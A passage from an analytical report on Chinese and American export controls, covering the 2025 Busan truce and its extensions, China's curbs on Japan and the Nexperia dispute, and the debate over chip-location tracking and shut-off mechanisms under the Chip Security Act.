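On 30 October 2025, three weeks after MOFCOM issued Notice 61, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to a truce. China would suspend the October notices for a year, and the United States would suspend the 50% ownership rule it had announced ten days before the notices. The truce is evidence of what the controls were for, because each government had to decide which of its restrictions it could give up and what it wanted in return.

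### What each side gave up

The two governments published separate accounts of the truce. MOFCOM set out three explicit exchanges, on tariffs, export controls and shipping. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) has one list of Chinese actions and a shorter list of American ones, but does not pair actions from the two lists.

MOFCOM made the pairings in the first three rows of the table. For the last two rows, neither government named a counterpart, so those pairings are inferences. The end dates come from the extensions of November 2026.

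| China suspended | The United States suspended | Now runs until |
|---|---|---|
| The six notices of 9 October 2025 | The 50% ownership rule | 10 January 2027 |
| A 24% tariff on American goods | A 24% tariff on Chinese goods | 10 January 2027 |
| Port fees on American-linked ships and related measures | Port fees and other measures against Chinese shipping | 10 January 2027 (American side: 9 January) |
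| Measures against 27 American companies on two blacklists | Probably the tariffs | 10 January 2027 |
| The near-ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | Nothing specific | 27 January 2027 |

China gained a lot by suspending its October notices in exchange for the suspension of the 50% rule. Caixin's *Export Rule That Roped in 20,000 Chinese Firms Suspended in U.S.-China Deal* (2025) puts the number of Chinese firms affected by the rule at about 20,000. Washington also dropped an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, according to TVB News' *White House releases fact sheet with new details on U.S.-China trade deal* (2025). But Trump had threatened that tariff in response to the October notices, so dropping it only returned China to its position before it issued them.

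The tariff exchange has since become less valuable to China. American courts have invalidated the tariffs Trump imposed under an emergency powers law, and his administration plans to replace them with tariffs under Section 301, a different trade law. If the rulings stand, the United States gives up little by leaving the 24% tariff suspended. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of 24 pct additional tariff on U.S. goods* (2026) reports that China's tariff commission is aware of the plan and will adjust its own tariffs based on what the United States does next.

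China blacklisted the companies in April 2025, putting 16 on the control list and 11 on the unreliable entity list. It listed the 11 two days after Trump's "reciprocal" tariffs, so tariff relief is its most likely demand in return for removing the companies.

The near-ban on gallium is harder to match with an American concession. China imposed it in December 2024, a day after the United States announced new controls on chipmaking, and neither government's account of the truce mentions lifting those controls. The closest passage in the American account describes a Chinese promise to issue general licences for gallium, germanium, antimony, graphite and rare earths "for the benefit of U.S. end users". MOFCOM could hardly have kept that promise while refusing nearly all such exports to the United States, so it probably suspended the near-ban as part of the wider bargain.

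China also promised to buy at least 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year until 2028 and to end its investigations of American chip companies.

### Which controls stayed in force

The October notices have been suspended since November 2025. On 23 September 2026, after meeting Vice-Premier He Lifeng, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a two-month extension of the truce, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). MOFCOM and the customs authority made China's part of the extension official on 9 November, a day before the first suspension ended.

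The near-ban's first suspension ran until 27 November 2026, and on 24 November MOFCOM extended it to 27 January 2027, as Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports. If the rest of the truce collapses on 10 January, American buyers of gallium will have another 17 days before the near-ban returns.

The ordinary licensing requirements have stayed in force throughout. Exporters need a licence for gallium, germanium and graphite under the 2023 rules, and for seven rare earths and some magnets under the April 2025 rules. China also still bans exports of dual-use items to American military users, under the first clause of the notice that imposed the near-ban.

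A suspended control can still restrict exports. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) explains that Chinese companies must still apply to MOFCOM to sell dual-use items to any of the 16, and that MOFCOM will license sales that meet its requirements. The same officials who enforced the ban now decide on each application. After MOFCOM suspended the near-ban, the wafer maker AXT still reported no permits for American customers.

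The White House said the general licences would mean the "de facto removal" of the controls China had imposed since 2023, but MOFCOM's account of the truce mentions neither general licences nor the April 2025 controls. The ministry approved some general licences that December, but it can still suspend or revoke them. On this point the American account was wrong, or at least described something China had not publicly agreed to.

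### Why a suspended rule still gives leverage

When MOFCOM suspends a notice, it keeps the text, the list of goods and the application forms, so it does not have to draft or announce anything to bring the notice back. The October notices return when the suspension ends unless officials act first.

Suppose a Japanese company has agreed to deliver motors to a Dutch customer in early March 2027, and the motors contain enough Chinese dysprosium to fall under Notice 61. Today the company needs no Chinese licence. If the notice returns on 11 January, it will have to apply for one, and MOFCOM's usual limit of 45 working days will end in mid-March at the earliest. A careful company would already be working out the Chinese content of its motors and asking its suppliers for records, which is much of the work of complying with the notice, even though the notice is suspended.

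If China repealed the controls, it would make its concession only once. Washington could then adopt new restrictions without losing anything, and China would have to write a new rule and take the blame for starting another round. Each two-month extension of a suspension is a new concession, which China can withhold if it dislikes what the United States has done in the meantime. China can also let a suspension lapse and blame the lapse on failed talks.

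Suspending the October notices also benefits China commercially. Enforcing them would probably have raised prices outside China and helped investors justify new refineries elsewhere, while repealing them would have removed the threat of restrictions. During the suspension, China keeps exporting material at prices that are hard for a new plant to match, and buyers know that it could restrict supply again. But buyers who have to plan two months at a time have a good reason to look for other suppliers, so China cannot extend the threat indefinitely without weakening the dependence that makes it effective.

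Beijing may not have chosen the two-month term as a tactic. Bessent presented the extension as a way to allow longer economic talks, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026). The two sides were discussing a $60 billion package of reciprocal tariff cuts, and a short extension is a normal way to keep such talks going.

The deadline also gives Washington leverage. Unless BIS extends its suspension again, the 50% rule returns in January as well, and thousands of Chinese companies would lose access to American goods. Bessent complained in September that China had fallen short on a promise to buy farm products other than soybeans.

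### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Both governments added restrictions despite the truce. In June 2026 MOFCOM put ten more American companies on its control list. It later added 40 products in AI, biotechnology and solar power to a list that requires exporters to register before they ship, according to Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies*.

The most important American addition came on 16 November 2026, a week after China extended its suspensions and in the same week that Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen. Until then, a Chinese AI company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could rent time on them in a Malaysian data centre. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes three main changes, which took effect on 19 November:

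- Suppliers need a licence for advanced chips used in a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or countries under an American arms embargo, or to companies with a parent there.
- Advanced chips need a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion, unless the buyer is an American company or its subsidiary.
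- Contract chipmakers have fewer ways to show that a chip they make for an unapproved designer is not a controlled AI chip.

BIS (2026) presents the rule as closing a gap in its controls on chip shipments. Domestic politics probably influenced the timing. Dille (2026) calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang.

China responded the next day. A foreign ministry spokesperson called the rule "typical economic coercion" and long-arm jurisdiction, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion": Chinese foreign ministry* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that MOFCOM accused Washington of interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and said China would take countermeasures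 if the United States persisted.

MOFCOM also said that the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents. Neither government's account of the Busan truce includes an American promise to stop adding chip controls. In its account, MOFCOM said that both sides confirmed the outcomes of the September 2025 Madrid talks, where Chinese commentators believe Washington made such a promise. But the only Madrid outcomes MOFCOM mentioned concern investment and TikTok, so the dispute over what the Americans agreed to there remains unsettled.

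A week after its threat, MOFCOM could easily have carried it out by letting the suspension of the near-ban expire, which would have cut off gallium and germanium, both used in chips. Officials extended the suspension instead. MOFCOM does not appear to have taken any countermeasure against the rule by early December, though it was still protesting other American actions. On 2 December Xinhua carried the ministry's objection to an American advisory on the risks of doing business in China.

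In October 2025 China had taken only ten days to respond to the 50% rule. This time it may have held back to protect the tariff talks, or it may be waiting until January, when it could respond by letting the suspensions lapse. Either way, the threat of restoring the October notices did not deter Washington from tightening its chip controls. So far, China's leverage has secured only the continued suspension of the 50% rule.

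### Bargaining or national security?

The Chinese government says the controls protect national security. In October 2025 MOFCOM called the rare-earth notices a legitimate step in refining China's export control system, and cited military conflicts around the world and the military uses of medium and heavy rare earths.

Those uses were the same in November, when MOFCOM suspended the notices worldwide. If MOFCOM was worried that companies in Korea or Germany were passing Chinese rare earths to military users, an American promise about the ownership of Chinese companies did not reduce that risk. The exchange is much easier to explain if China wanted the notices as something to trade for relief from the 50% rule, or was at least willing to use them that way.

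Chinese commentary on the extensions mixes the two explanations. Zhou Mi, a researcher quoted by Global Times, said that the controls mainly serve to safeguard national security and help prevent international instability. Zhou also described the latest suspension of the near-ban as "continued goodwill and flexibility", although governments don't usually relax security measures to show goodwill.

The official explanation fits the controls that China kept better than those it suspended. The ban on exports to American military users has the most direct connection to national security, and China has not suspended it in return for any concession. The April 2025 licensing rules are weaker evidence, because China had reason to keep them for either security or bargaining. They let officials check whether a magnet is going into a weapon, but they also led Washington to negotiate over chip design software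 in London.

The two explanations also conflict less under Chinese law than they seem to in English. The Export Control Law protects "national security and interests", and relief for thousands of Chinese companies is a national interest. China can therefore truthfully say that the October notices served the law's purposes, though it is harder to argue that they were needed to keep rare earths away from foreign armies.

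The same doubt applies to the American controls. BIS justified the 50% rule by saying that blacklisted companies were evading controls through new subsidiaries. It then left that loophole open for more than a year as part of a deal that also covered soybeans and port fees. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) cites a law for restricting foreign companies that threaten national security, but it does not explain why the United States can safely wait until January. The remote-access rule adds to the doubt. According to BIS, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, and the Treasury secretary is also one of the officials negotiating the truce with China.

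John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule, saying that America's best AI chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Less than a year earlier, Trump had agreed to let Nvidia sell China its second-best chip in return for a payment to the US government.

A government can give up a security rule in a trade deal even if the rule was not a pretext. American arms makers need rare-earth magnets, so Washington may have judged that a steady supply would do more for its security than stricter checks on Chinese subsidiaries. Beijing could have made a similar calculation about its technology companies. But a government that has traded away one security rule will find it harder to convince the other side that it won't trade away the next. If China lets Notice 61 return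 in January because of the remote-access rule, it will be using a control on magnets, justified as a way to prevent military diversion, to contest a rule about renting computers in Malaysia.

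## Controls used in political and corporate disputes: Japan and Nexperia

In most of its disputes with Washington, China could point to an American tariff or export control that came first. Three disputes with other countries test the claim that China restricts supply only in response to such measures. Chinese supplies stopped or slowed after Japan arrested a Chinese fishing captain in 2010, after the Dutch government intervened in the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia in September 2025, and after Japan's prime minister made a remark about Taiwan in November 2025.

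### The reported embargo of 2010

On 7 September 2010, a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard ships near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims as the Diaoyu Islands. Japan detained the trawler's captain, and China demanded his release. About two weeks later, Japanese traders said that Chinese customs officers had stopped clearing rare earths bound for Japan. Japan released the captain on 24 September.

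China denied imposing an embargo, and no written order has come to light. The best evidence of an embargo is the timing and the number of traders who reported the same problem at once. But China had already cut its 2010 rare-earth export quota by about 40% in July, so supplies would have been tight that autumn anyway. Japanese import figures for individual ports show no uniform fall after the collision. The complaints also continued for weeks after the captain went home, when holding up shipments could no longer help secure his release.

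The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026) states as fact that China ordered an embargo, which is more than this evidence supports. Customs officers probably held up some shipments because of the dispute, but it is unclear who told them to. It is also hard to say how much the shortage contributed to the captain's release, because China was applying other pressure, including detaining four Japanese company employees.

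The episode had a clearer effect on Japanese policy. In 2011 Japanese organisations invested in Lynas, an Australian rare-earth company, and by late 2025 Japan had reduced China's share of its rare-earth imports from roughly 90% to 60–70%.

### From conservation to security

In 2012 the United States, the European Union and Japan challenged China's export quotas and duties on rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The case did not concern the alleged embargo. China argued that it was conserving limited resources and protecting the environment, both of which WTO rules allow as grounds for some restrictions.

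China lost the WTO case in 2014, first before a panel and then on appeal. A country that relies on the conservation exception must also restrict production or consumption at home. The panel found that China's quotas served its industrial policy rather than conservation. The quotas kept material available to Chinese factories while foreign buyers faced shortages. China dropped them in January 2015.

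China justifies the controls it has introduced since 2023 on national security grounds instead. That justification is easier to defend at the WTO, whose security exception leaves governments more discretion, particularly over goods that supply foreign armed forces. The United States is also badly placed to object, because it has told the WTO that its own chip controls are security matters that a panel cannot review.

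Security, the new justification, also suits licences better than quotas. Conservation is a reason to limit total exports regardless of who receives them, so a quota hurts foreign buyers in general. Security is a reason to examine each buyer, so a government can use licences to put pressure on a single country, for example by supplying a German carmaker while refusing a Japanese one.

### The January 2026 ban on Japan

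On 7 November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested in parliament that Japan might respond militarily to an attack on Taiwan if the attack threatened Japan's survival. China demanded that she retract the remark, and she refused. Nakagawa, Yokoi and Karasawa (2026), lawyers at the Japanese firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune, trace the notice that MOFCOM issued on 6 January 2026 to her remark.

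When asked why it had imposed the controls, MOFCOM (2026) first cited the Japanese leader's "erroneous remarks" on Taiwan, which it called gross interference in China's internal affairs. It then mentioned national security and non-proliferation. It did not accuse Japan of abusing export controls, which is the condition for reciprocal measures under Article 48 of the Export Control Law.

The notice took effect immediately and covers all dual-use items. It bans exports to Japanese military users, for Japanese military uses, and to anyone else in Japan whose use of the goods could help increase the country's military capabilities. The December 2024 ban on exports to American military users did not include that last category. In a legal analysis for Japanese companies, the Japan External Trade Organization (JETRO, 2026), a government agency, points out that nobody has defined the category. It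 could cover a civilian supplier whose parts or tools end up in a weapons factory.

People in other countries are also liable if they pass Chinese dual-use items to Japan in breach of the ban. For example, a Korean dealer could not legally sell Chinese yttrium to a Japanese naval shipyard. JETRO thinks the wording probably covers resale within Japan too. Unlike the suspended Notice 61, the ban does not cover foreign-made products that merely contain Chinese materials.

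On 24 February MOFCOM put 20 Japanese organisations on its control list, the first from Japan. Most were defence businesses, including shipbuilding and aircraft-engine units of Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, but the list also included the National Defense Academy and Japan's space agency (ChemRadar, 2026). MOFCOM also published names from its watch list for the first time. It placed another 20 Japanese organisations on that list because it could not verify who was using Chinese goods or for what. They included Subaru, which makes aircraft as well as cars, and the electronics company TDK (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

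The watch list always requires exporters to obtain a separate licence and provide a risk assessment. They must also promise in writing that the goods will not strengthen Japan's military. On 29 June, MOFCOM added 20 more organisations to each list. Those added to the control list included the National Institute for Defense Studies and two military research centres (Liu, Ding and Xing, 2026, *China includes 20 Japanese entities on watch list*).

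### Which minerals stopped

China's trade data suggest that officials were restricting some supplies before the government issued a notice. The Straits Times reports that China last exported dysprosium or terbium to Japan in October 2025, just before Takaichi's remark. Exporters already needed licences for both metals under the April 2025 rules, so MOFCOM could stop the trade by not approving applications.

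Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals* (2026) presents data on 16 controlled minerals. China had exported no dysprosium, terbium, unalloyed yttrium or unalloyed scandium to Japan since January. It had also stopped exporting molybdenum powder, used in missile parts, and some forms of tungsten. Exports of some gallium products stopped from January to April. Germanium and graphite exports barely changed, although both need licences. Magnet exports continued at a lower level, and fell by 35% between April and May.

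China stopped exporting only some minerals to Japan, and those tend to have military uses. The Straits Times interpreted this as an attempt to hurt Japan without provoking the United States. Japanese companies have reduced the effect by recycling. Mitsubishi Materials, one of the largest tungsten processors, now gets about 70% of its tungsten feedstock from scrap.

The most serious shortage is of yttrium, which has no easy substitute in the heat-resistant coatings used in jet engines and power plants, and which also protects chipmaking tools. Naumova (2026), summarising a Financial Times report for the Russian newspaper Kommersant, gives the price as $9 per kilogram in China and $1,150 to $1,175 outside it, almost 130 times as much. In October 2026 Japan had only a few months' supply left and asked the United States to press China to relax the controls.

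By then American and Japanese officials had already met to discuss the shortage (Alper, 2026, *US, Japanese officials discussed China’s yttrium curbs ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*). Alper also reports that nearly 200 stock exchange filings by Japanese companies mentioned rare earths in May and June, and more than two-thirds of them described export controls as an actual or possible harm to the business. The filings show widespread concern, but not how much production the companies had lost.

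China has also enforced its controls against individuals. In May, Chinese authorities detained two Japanese employees of the Fuji Electric group, accusing them of trying to take rare-earth products out of the country.

### The "remilitarization" argument

China's explanation has changed since January. MOFCOM (2026) said the February lists were meant to curb Japan's "remilitarization" and keep it from acquiring nuclear weapons, without mentioning Taiwan. It added that Japanese companies acting in good faith had nothing to worry about. The foreign ministry gave the same two aims in October, according to Global Times' *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions* (2026).

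Part of this argument is reasonable. If a neighbouring government says it might fight China's forces, China has a reason not to supply that government's shipyards and missile makers. The United States bars sales to Chinese military users on similar grounds. Most of the organisations on the control list work for Japan's armed forces.

But the argument does not explain why shipments of some metals fell to zero. Carmakers use dysprosium and terbium in motor magnets, so if MOFCOM were refusing only military buyers, some civilian orders should have got through. Exporters may have stopped applying out of caution, but it would be surprising if they had done so for a whole year with a major customer. The demand for a retraction is also hard to explain by a purely military aim, because withdrawing the remark would not leave Japan with fewer ships or missiles.

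Japan's government calls for restraint in more general terms. At a meeting of Asia-Pacific ministers hosted by China on 3 November 2026, its trade minister, Ryosei Akazawa, urged governments to agree that they should not impose arbitrary export restrictions on critical minerals, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026).

China has not got what it asked for. Takaichi attended the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen later that month without holding talks with Xi. Reuters' *From tarmac to APEC summit table, Japan's PM cuts a lonely figure* (2026) reports that she said there had been "no change whatsoever" in Japan's position on Taiwan since 1972, when Japan said it understood and respected China's claim. She also declined to say whether Japan would intervene in a war. Her response was more cautious than her original remark but did not retract it, and the dispute was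 unresolved when she left.

### The Dutch intervention in Nexperia

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes diodes, transistors and other simple chips. Many cost only a few cents, but a car contains hundreds of them. Nexperia's owner is the Chinese company Wingtech, which the United States put on its Entity List in December 2024. The American 50% ownership rule of 29 September 2025 extended the list's restrictions to Nexperia.

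The next day the Dutch economy minister invoked a 1952 law on the availability of goods, which no government had used, to gain the power to block or reverse decisions by Nexperia's management. Within days, at the request of other Nexperia managers, an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng. The Dutch government said it was worried that Nexperia's technology and production capacity would leave Europe.

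On 4 October MOFCOM barred Nexperia's Chinese business and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished chips. Nexperia makes many of its wafers in Germany and Britain but sends them to a plant in Dongguan, China, that cuts them into chips, packages them and tests them. The head of Nexperia's Chinese business said the plant had handled about 70% of the company's shipments, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). China could hold up chips made largely in Europe because it controlled the last stage of production.

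The shortage affected carmakers within weeks. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico and cut output in the United States and Canada, and European carmakers warned of stoppages. Other companies make similar chips, but a carmaker must test and approve a replacement first, which can take months. The chips are much less advanced than those the United States withholds from China, but losing them stopped factories sooner.

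### Who was to blame for the shortage?

MOFCOM blamed the Dutch government, saying it had interfered improperly in a company's affairs and thrown the global supply chain into turmoil. It wanted the Netherlands to withdraw the order and restore Wingtech's rights. European governments and carmakers replied that the chips were ordinary civilian parts and that their buyers were not involved in the dispute.

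In the essay translated by Geopolitechs, the Chinese trade law professor Cui Fan writes that the Dutch government acted under American pressure and cited the 50% rule. The Dutch denied acting on American instructions, but court papers show that American officials had told them in June 2025 that Nexperia would probably have to replace its chief executive to be exempt from the coming restrictions. American pressure is probably not the whole explanation, though, because the Amsterdam court had its own reason to intervene. It had evidence that Zhang had made Nexperia order far more wafers than it needed from another company Zhang controlled.

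If Cui is right, the export ban was an indirect response to an American export control. Even so, it mainly hurt carmakers in countries that had not adopted the 50% rule.

### The outcome so far

The governments settled their part of the dispute fairly quickly. After Trump and Xi met in Busan on 30 October 2025, China began exempting chips for civilian use from the ban. On 19 November the Dutch minister suspended the order but could not suspend the court's measures, so Wingtech did not regain control of Nexperia.

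The two halves of Nexperia then began to separate. Each had cut off something the other needed, which gave both a reason to become independent. In late October the Dutch side had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, saying the Chinese side had not paid for them. The Chinese side looked for other wafer suppliers and, according to Yicai Global, gradually rebuilt a supply chain in China.

*China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss* (Wang, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Chinese and Dutch governments agreed to help Nexperia and Wingtech settle through consultation. The companies went to court instead. A court in Dongguan froze about 2.14 billion yuan (roughly $330 million) in assets belonging to Nexperia and an affiliate, according to *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (Global Times, 2026). In November Nexperia began a $2 billion claim against Wingtech,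 Zhang and two of Nexperia's Chinese units, accusing them of building a competing supply chain. *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (Global Times, 2026) reports that Wingtech denies the accusations.

Wingtech's position was getting worse by mid-November. The Amsterdam court further restricted Wingtech's dealings with Nexperia, and Wingtech's shares had lost more than 70% of their value since the start of the year, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) adds that the court-appointed officials overseeing Nexperia were about to ask investors whether they would buy a stake, possibly a majority. Wingtech says the officials also proposed splitting off Nexperia's Chinese operations, but the officials deny planning this. China's export ban helped get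 the Dutch order suspended, but Wingtech may still lose ownership of Nexperia.

### Replies in kind and pressure over other matters

A Chinese restriction is a reply in kind if it cuts off supplies after another government has cut off supplies to China. By that test, the 2010 episode and China's main controls since 2024 fall into several groups. The demands in the table are partly inferred, because MOFCOM rarely states its demands.

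| China's restriction | What came first | What China seems to have wanted | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare earths to Japan, 2010 (if deliberate) | Arrest of a fishing captain | The captain's release | Pressure over another matter |
| Near-ban on gallium and germanium for the United States, December 2024 | American chip controls | Deterrence of further controls | Reply in kind |
| Rare-earth licences, April 2025 | American tariffs | Relief from tariffs | Reply to a trade measure, but not in kind |
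| Nexperia chips, October 2025 | Dutch control over a Chinese-owned company | Return of control to Wingtech | Reply to a seizure of control, not in kind |
| Notice 61, October 2025 | American 50% ownership rule | Relief from the rule | Reply in kind, but much wider |
| Dual-use items to Japan, January 2026 | A remark about Taiwan | A retraction | Pressure over another matter |

Nexperia is the hardest case to classify. The Dutch government had acted against a Chinese company, and China restricted that company's own products, so the response was closely connected to the grievance. But the Netherlands had not cut off supplies to China, and most of the factories that ran short of them were outside the Netherlands.

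The reason for the controls is much clearer in the Japanese case because MOFCOM stated it. Japan had restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in July 2023, which would have given Beijing grounds to retaliate in kind. Yet Chinese gallium was still reaching Japan in early 2025, as was dysprosium that October. The dysprosium shipments stopped only after Takaichi spoke about Taiwan.

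## China's objections to tracking and shut-off functions in chips

China made its most specific objection to hardware-based controls in a dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip. The United States stopped the chip's sale to China in April 2025, then promised in July to license it again. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and data security, summoned Nvidia to explain the risk that the chip contained "backdoors", or hidden ways into a device that bypass its security.

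### The H20 summons

The CAC explained its suspicion in a statement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). It said that American lawmakers had called for exported advanced chips to include "tracking and location" features, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were already mature. The CAC told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit supporting documents.

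The first ground was accurate. Senator Tom Cotton had introduced a bill in May that would require location verification, and the White House's AI Action Plan, published a week before the summons, recommended exploring it. The second ground was much weaker. The CAC did not name the experts or claim to have found a backdoor, and a technology can be mature without being in the H20. The CAC may have been relying on a Reuters report from early May, in which Representative Bill Foster, a physicist, said much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips.

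Nvidia replied the same day that its chips have no backdoors and give nobody a way to access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued publicly that chips should not have kill switches, because hackers could use them too. The CAC also considered a shut-off function dangerous, but it disagreed with Nvidia about whether the H20 had one.

Under Chinese law, a summons is not a penalty. Geopolitechs puts the likely maximum fine for a company at 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), which is trivial for Nvidia. A formal cybersecurity review was a much greater threat. The CAC opened one into the American memory maker Micron on 31 March 2023, and Micron's products failed it seven weeks later. Operators of critical infrastructure then had to stop buying Micron's products, and many other Chinese companies became wary of buying them.

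Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying Nvidia chips, but the CAC does not appear to have opened a review of Nvidia or published any finding about the H20. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that the authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip designed for China.

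### What the Chip Security Act requires

The *Chip Security Act*, a bill that U.S. Senator Cotton introduced on 8 May 2025, covers advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. Within 180 days of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require location verification on any covered chip before a company exports it, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. Licensed exporters would also have to report credible information that someone had moved a chip, passed it to another user or tampered with it. The department could keep a record of each chip's location and current user.

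Cui Fan, the trade law professor who advises MOFCOM, writes in the essay translated by Geopolitechs that exported chips would also need a "remote shutdown" feature within a year of the bill's enactment, to prevent unauthorised use. He calls the American think-tank proposals for "on-chip governance" that preceded the bill "essentially a hardware-level backdoor system".

The bill does not require a shut-off function. It gives the Commerce and Defense Departments a year to assess what further mechanisms, "if any", chips should have. The options they must examine include ways to check what a chip is being used for and "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. If the Commerce Department finds a further mechanism appropriate, it must require that mechanism within two years of completing the assessment, so a shut-off function could become compulsory about three years after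 enactment.

Cui's mistake is understandable because Foster told Reuters, before the House version appeared, that he wanted to keep unlicensed chips from starting up, which is much closer to Cui's description. The bill also gives China some reason to worry. A method for modifying smuggled chips would have to be built into every covered chip before export, so a buyer with a valid licence would own a chip that someone else could modify. Officials may also recommend further mechanisms for any national security or foreign policy objective that the commerce secretary considers appropriate.

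The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 is slower and looser than the 2025 bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique by a supporter of stricter rules, quotes its main clauses and compares them with the earlier bill.

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House committee version, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic requirement | Location verification, within 180 days | A way to detect illegal diversion, within a year |
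| Reporting of diversion or tampering | Within 180 days | Within a year |
| Assessment of further mechanisms | Within a year | Within two years |
| Adopting those mechanisms | Compulsory if found appropriate, within two years of the assessment | Optional, within two years of the assessment |

The most important change is in the first row. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms. According to Rehman, one of them is enough, and the Commerce Department decides which. The department could therefore carry out the law without changing any chips.

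### Three ways to check where a chip is

Inspectors visit the data centre and check that the chips are where the licence says they should be. This needs no new technology and reveals nothing about what the chips are doing. But the committee's text calls for "periodic" audits, and Rehman objects that an operator who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them. Inspectors also need the host country's consent.

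An attestation is a company's signed statement that its chips are where they should be. It is the cheapest method and the easiest to cheat, since a smuggler will readily sign a false statement. Its main use is legal, because prosecutors can punish a company for lying even if they cannot prove that it arranged the smuggling.

The third method times how long a chip takes to answer a server's query with a reply signed by its secret key. If the reply arrives after *t* milliseconds:

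maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × *t*

Suppose an exporter has a licence to send a chip to Johor, in Malaysia, just across the water from Singapore. A server in Singapore gets a reply from it in 2 milliseconds, so the chip is within 200 kilometres. If someone then moves the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, its replies will take at least 26 milliseconds.

A smuggler cannot beat this check by interfering with the connection, because interference can only add delay, which makes the chip look farther away than it is. The smuggler would have to extract the secret key and put it in a device in Johor, or else leave the chip disconnected. An honest operator's chip may fail the check if the network is slow, so the server would repeat the query and use the fastest reply. The method works less well near borders, since a 200-kilometre circle around a server in Hanoi includes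 part of southern China.

If a chip never replies, officials know it is missing but not where it is. The committee version would allow reasonable time for repairs, then require a report if the mechanism still fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted.

Location verification can help find a smuggled chip, but it doesn't stop anyone from using it. Some sceptics cited by Asia Times argue that by the time software locates a suspicious cluster, a Chinese company has already installed it. Officials could punish the seller and block the next shipment, but the cluster would keep running. Supporters of stricter controls may want to fix this weakness with a shut-off function. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips, verified before a chip can connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible,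 Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Such a licence could also serve as a shut-off function.

### The bill's progress and Nvidia's software

The Chip Security Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026, though Congress had not yet passed it. A House committee approved its version on 26 March by 42 votes to none, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* page. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a newsletter item reproduced by Senator Banks's office, reported in July that senators planned to add the bill and two other chip measures to the defence authorization bill that Congress passes every year.

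By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill for 2027 (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The scandal over Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese agent then made chip legislation more likely, according to lawmakers and advocates cited in Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026).

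On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add all three measures. Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed and that the final text was expected within days. One of the other measures would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

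The final deadlines may differ from those in the table. By August 2025, an amendment in the U.S. House (2025) had extended the deadline for location verification to a year. A later amendment, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, begins with an assessment of possible mechanisms.

Industry resistance has weakened too. In May 2025, according to Asia Times, Huang said it was impossible to find AI chips after they were sold. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had assured him in technical discussions that the company could do it. Foster has no written assurance, and Newsroom America reports that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

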